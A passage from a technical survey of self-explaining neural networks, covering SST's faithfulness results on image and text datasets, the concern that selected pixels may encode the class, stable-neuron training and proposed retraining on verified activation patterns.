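"x1 = 1" guarantees nothing, but it passes with zero and often with a random value. An attack exposes the problem if it gets close enough to the worst value. In the experiments, the attack started at a random point within a radius of 0.12 and took ten small steps.

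SST can change the network until the selected features are sufficient, while a solver that explains a finished network can only search for the right features. With the formula as it stands, changing the network is also easier than improving the selection. A tiny change in a feature's number rarely moves it across the hard threshold τ, so the threshold provides no useful gradient.

When Bassan and colleagues made ξ very small in the digit experiment with black replacements, the network kept selecting 50% of the pixels. They think the feature numbers barely moved from their random starting values, and that an arbitrary half of the image was enough for the network to recognise the digit. Such a selection is sufficient, but it doesn't show which pixels matter.

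### Results on images and text

Bassan and colleagues tested SST on three image datasets and two text datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, and ImageNet contains larger ones. IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. SNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the network classifies whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

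Faithfulness is the share of test inputs whose decision stayed the same after the replacement. For images, the table shows the version trained and tested with attacks. For text, the replacement was either a random word or a special token that stands for a hidden word.

| Dataset (replacement) | Share of input selected | Faithfulness | Change in accuracy (points) | Training time compared with normal |
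|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (attack) | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 | 5.8 times |
| CIFAR-10 (attack) | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 | 6.6 times |
| ImageNet (attack) | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 | 3.9 times |
| IMDB (hidden word) | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 | 2.0 times |
| IMDB (random word) | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 | 4.3 times |
| SNLI (hidden word) | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32 | 2.0 times |
| SNLI (random word) | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61 | 1.1 times |

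The ImageNet result is the weakest. The network lost 4.7 points of accuracy, and the attack still changed almost one decision in five.

SST's great advantage is speed. It produces each explanation together with the decision, in about a thousandth of a second for text and much less for images. The other methods in the comparison have to search for each explanation separately. One of them, SIS, which looks for a small set of features that keeps the network confident, took 4 seconds per digit and more than four minutes per ImageNet photograph.

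| Method | MNIST: size | MNIST: faithfulness | CIFAR-10: size | CIFAR-10: faithfulness | ImageNet: size | ImageNet: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.42% | 99.28% | 12.99% | 90.43% | 0.46% | 80.88% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 0.87% | 84.64% | 0.15% | 77.32% |
| Anchor | 8.98% | 97.51% | 20.88% | 86.47% | 20.29% | 88.94% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 60.7% | 92.41% | 78.97% | 90.92% |

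On digits, SST did best on both measures. On photographs, it fell between SIS, which selected less of the image, and gradient search, which selected most of it but was more faithful. On IMDB, SIS selected fewer words than SST (22.57%) with nearly the same faithfulness for hidden words (97.89%), so SST's main advantage there was speed. On SNLI, SST was far more faithful than the other methods but selected at least three times as many words as SIS.

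These comparisons also don't show whether a higher score comes from a better selection or from a network that handles masking better. SST explained networks trained on masked inputs, while the other methods explained ordinary networks.

An explanation that contains half of the words in a review is long, and 11 scattered pixels are hard to interpret. Bassan and colleagues tried selecting blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, which are easier to see. On images of digits, the selection grew to 4.26% of the image and faithfulness fell to 90.53%. On CIFAR-10, the selection grew to 22.93% and the accuracy loss grew to 4.54 points, while faithfulness rose slightly.

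### What the faithfulness figures can show

None of these explanations comes with a proof that it holds across a range of inputs. A single run of the network is enough to check a fixed replacement such as black, but random values and attacks test only some of the possible replacements. Bassan and colleagues didn't use a verifier, although the digit network had only 192 hidden neurons and verifiers have handled larger networks. They also didn't test whether every selected feature was necessary, so the selections may not be minimal.

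The figures for images have a more serious problem. On MNIST, the attack could change nearly 99% of the pixels, but each by at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the digit remained clearly visible. Training with such attacks is almost the same as ordinary adversarial training, which had already produced many empty explanations in the VeriX+ experiment. The 99.28% may therefore show mostly that the network is robust. Attacking the same network with no pixels fixed would help test this. If the result were close to 99%, the 11 selected pixels would contribute almost nothing, but Bassan and colleagues don't report this figure.

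Their experiments with other radii on CIFAR-10 add to the doubt:

| Radius | Share of pixels selected | Faithfulness | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.2% | 99.31% | −0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.91% | 95.09% | +0.7 |
| 0.12 | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 |
| 0.25 | 17.48% | 79.9% | −4.58 |
| 0.5 | 31.99% | 68.05% | −14.09 |

For any one network, a set of pixels that is sufficient at a radius of 0.05 is also sufficient at 0.01, so 0.01 is the easier requirement. Yet the network trained at 0.01 selected eleven times as many pixels as the one trained at 0.05. Each row is a separately trained network, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the size of a selection depends heavily on how the training happened to go.

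The method failed on CIFAR-10 when random replacements could take any value. The network selected half of the pixels, but only 15.95% of its decisions stayed the same, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When the random values were limited to a radius of 0.12, the network selected 9.4% of the pixels, and 87.92% of its decisions stayed the same.

### Can the selection give away the answer?

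Eleven of 784 pixels seem too few to distinguish a 3 from an 8, but a network can pass a faithfulness test even if they are too few. The part that selects pixels has access to the whole image, so it can identify the digit and then select pixels whose positions encode it. The second run only has to decode the positions. Jethani and colleagues raised this objection in 2021 against methods that learn to select features.

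Suppose a network has two input features, selects x1 whenever it has decided on class 1 and x2 whenever it has decided on class 2, and replaces the other feature with 0. The masked inputs then look like (0.7, 0) for class 1 and (0, 0.7) for class 2. If the network learns to recognise these two forms, every decision stays the same after masking and every explanation has just one feature, but the value of that feature, here 0.7, plays no part in the explanation.

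A digit image has more than enough room for such a code. There are more than 10²⁴ ways to choose 11 of its 784 pixels, and the code needs only ten of them, one per digit. SST also makes a code easy to learn, because the same network selects the pixels and classifies the masked image, and training rewards it when its predictions for the full and masked images agree.

Bassan and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but one of their experiments is relevant. They took the networks trained with one kind of replacement and measured their faithfulness with the others:

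| Trained on MNIST with | Attack | Random values | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
| Random values | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
| Black | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |

When the network was given only the 11 pixels on a black background, it did about as well as guessing. So the pixels alone contained neither enough of the digit nor a code that the network could use. The network didn't need a code, because the rest of the image still showed the digit. This answers the charge of cheating for the most striking result, but it also weakens the explanation, because most people wouldn't call 11 pixels a sufficient reason if they can't support the decision alone.

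The objection is stronger for the network trained with black replacements, which selected 23.69% of the image, or about 186 pixels. In the second run it received only those pixels, and 96.52% of its decisions stayed the same. The pixels may show enough of the digit to identify it, or their arrangement may signal the answer. We can't tell which from the other two columns, because the rest of the digit is visible in both.

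In text, the token for a hidden word shows which positions were not selected, which would make a code easier to read. The SNLI network trained with this token kept only 44.81% of its decisions when random words replaced it, while guessing among three classes would give about 33%. For IMDB, the figure was 75.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. A code would explain these drops, but so would the random words themselves, since a stray "not" is evidence for a different answer.

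One reply to the objection is to test the selected features with a separate network. Jethani and colleagues proposed training this network on inputs with randomly hidden features. Because it isn't trained on the selecting network's choices, it can't have learned a code from them, and it can identify the class only if the selected features contain the information. Bassan and colleagues criticise random masking as a way of training the main network, because it doesn't specify which features to hide or how many, and may hide critical ones. For the separate network, though, this arbitrariness is an advantage, because random masks contain no information about the class.

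Bassan and colleagues suggest varying the replacement during training. That would make a code harder for a network to use, although the network might learn a different code for each kind of replacement.

A proof over the full range of the free features is the most complete answer. In the two-feature example, a verifier would reject "x1 = 0.7" if even one value of x2 led to class 2. No special value would mark x2 as unselected, so there would be nothing to decode. A proof within a small radius would settle less, because most of the image would again be visible.

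SST and a verifier could work well together. The verifier would check the 11 selected pixels in one call, and if they passed, the deletion loop would need to test only those 11 instead of all 784. Bassan and colleagues did not try this combination, which would quickly show how many of SST's selections are sufficient reasons in the strict sense.

### Training neurons to keep their state

Verifiers are faster when most neurons are stable, meaning always on or always off for the permitted inputs. Xiao, who had worked with Tjeng on verifying image networks, and other colleagues proposed in 2018 to increase the number of stable neurons during training. If l and u are the lower and upper limits of a neuron's sum while the input moves within a radius, training adds the penalty

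−tanh(1 + l · u)

for each neuron. The product l · u is negative only if the neuron can change state, so reducing the penalty pushes both limits to the same side of zero.

At (1, −1) with a radius of 0.1, the sum for N11 in the example network lies between 1.8 and 2, so the neuron is stable and its penalty is almost exactly −1. The sum for N12 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, which gives a penalty of −0.76. Training would tend to move the sum for N12 away from zero.

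Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have stable neurons so that robustness could be verified faster, but this training could also help with explanations. Faster queries would leave fewer pixels undecided in methods like FaVeX. The benefit could be larger for explanations that fix hidden neurons. Kolárik and colleagues recommend leaving a neuron free if its sum is close to zero. After training for stability, fewer neurons should have sums close to zero, so the program could safely fix more neurons.

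However, stability has to remain local. If every neuron kept the same state over the whole input range, the network would be a single linear formula and could separate two classes only with a flat boundary. So when an explanation lets features take any value, some neurons will still change state, unless the network is too simple to be of much use.

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) trained networks with a related kind of guarantee. Their explanations are input gradients, which Ross and colleagues had also used in training. For each gradient, the program calculates an interval guaranteed to contain its value for every input in a small box. Training then penalizes wide intervals, so that similar inputs get similar explanations.

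In the example network, the gradient of y1 with respect to x2 is −0.5 when N12 is off and −0.7 when N12 and N21 are both on. In a box where neither neuron switches on or off, the gradient is constant and the interval could shrink to a single value. In an experiment with two crescent-shaped classes, strengthening the penalty made the network more linear until it separated the classes with a straight line.

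Calculating the intervals takes about as long as running the network four times. Wicker and colleagues report that only their training method produced certificates for all six of their datasets, which ranged from financial records to medical images. Their work shows that training can use a guaranteed bound directly, without a slow solver. However, the bound applies to the stability of importance scores and does not provide a condition that guarantees a class.

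### Training on constraints from hidden neurons

Training could also target activation patterns, by extracting a pattern that guarantees a class and then retraining the network so that the pattern becomes shorter or covers more inputs. No published method from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this with proved patterns. Kolárik and colleagues, whose explanations depend most directly on hidden neurons, name convolutional networks and other activation functions as next steps, but not retraining.

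Several projects have tried parts of the idea. An early example is *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, in which González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrained a deep network to make rules easier to extract, including rules for concepts in its hidden layers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes a family of methods that treat each neuron's inputs and output as 0 or 1 and add penalties to keep the network sparse, much like the methods of the 1990s.

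In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) extract a small set of rules from a trained medical classifier and build a new network around them. These rules are fixed, whereas RuleNet alternated between inserting rules and further training.

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, come closer to training on an explanation of the neurons themselves. They measure how strongly a neuron's output indicates a class, using a set of sample inputs. All samples start with equal weight, and each weight is then multiplied by e raised to the neuron's output for that sample. The strength is

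D = ½ · log(odds of the class after reweighting / odds before)

In the example network, the output y1 is 0.5 and 0.3 for the class 1 samples (0, −1) and (1, 0), and −0.1 and −0.2 for the class 2 samples (0, 1) and (1, 1). The odds of class 1 rise from 1 to about 1.74, so D is 0.28. Training adds e^(−D) to the loss for every output neuron, which rewards neurons that clearly indicate their own class.

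Hornischer and Leitgeb trained two copies of a digit network from the same starting weights, one with this extra loss and one without. Both were more than 99% accurate. They then took images of other digits and altered the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that most strongly indicated a chosen digit, to see if the network would switch to it. With the extra loss, this worked in 60% to 80% of cases for every digit. In an earlier network without it, six digits were below 60%. The extra loss has no term for robustness, but it also improved accuracy under attack. At an attack strength of 0.15, accuracy was 78.6% with the loss and 69.9% without it. The loss applies only to the output neurons, all measurements use samples, and the method does not guarantee any individual decision.

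The missing experiment would join methods that already exist. For one class, the steps could be:

1. Train a network, and find an activation pattern that most training inputs of the class share.
2. Ask a verifier to prove that the pattern guarantees the class, and drop the neurons it doesn't need.
3. Turn the pattern into a penalty, for example max(0, sum of the neuron) for a neuron that has to be off.
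4. Retrain with the usual prediction error plus this penalty on inputs of the class.
5. Extract and prove the pattern again, because the old proof may not hold for the new weights.
6. Compare the result with a network that trained equally long without the penalty.

Geng and colleagues have tested the first two steps on small networks, and DL2 has tested the general method of turning logical conditions into penalties. No one has yet tested using a proved hidden-neuron pattern as the penalty, or repeating the cycle.

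In the example network, the pattern "N11 on and N12 off" covers 25% of the box. It misses the input (1, 0), where the penalty for N12 is 1. If retraining changed N12 from ReLU(x1 + x2) to ReLU(x2), the penalty at (1, 0) would fall to zero and the pattern would cover 50% of the box.

The proof remains valid in this case because it uses only the second layer. This suggests that engineers could save time by retraining only the layers before the pattern and keeping the proof for the layers after it, but only if the proof doesn't depend on what the earlier layers compute.

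Retraining also changes the network's result on 10% of the box, mostly from a tie to class 1 or from class 2 to a tie. If those inputs matter, the wider explanation may not be worth these changes.

Training could also satisfy the penalty in useless ways. It could turn N12 off for every input, so that the condition "N12 off" would always hold and explain nothing. It could also make a single neuron near the output respond only to class 1. The pattern would then merely repeat the decision, as a selection of pixels does when their positions encode the answer. A fair test would therefore have to translate the pattern into conditions on the inputs, and measure the length and coverage of those conditions.
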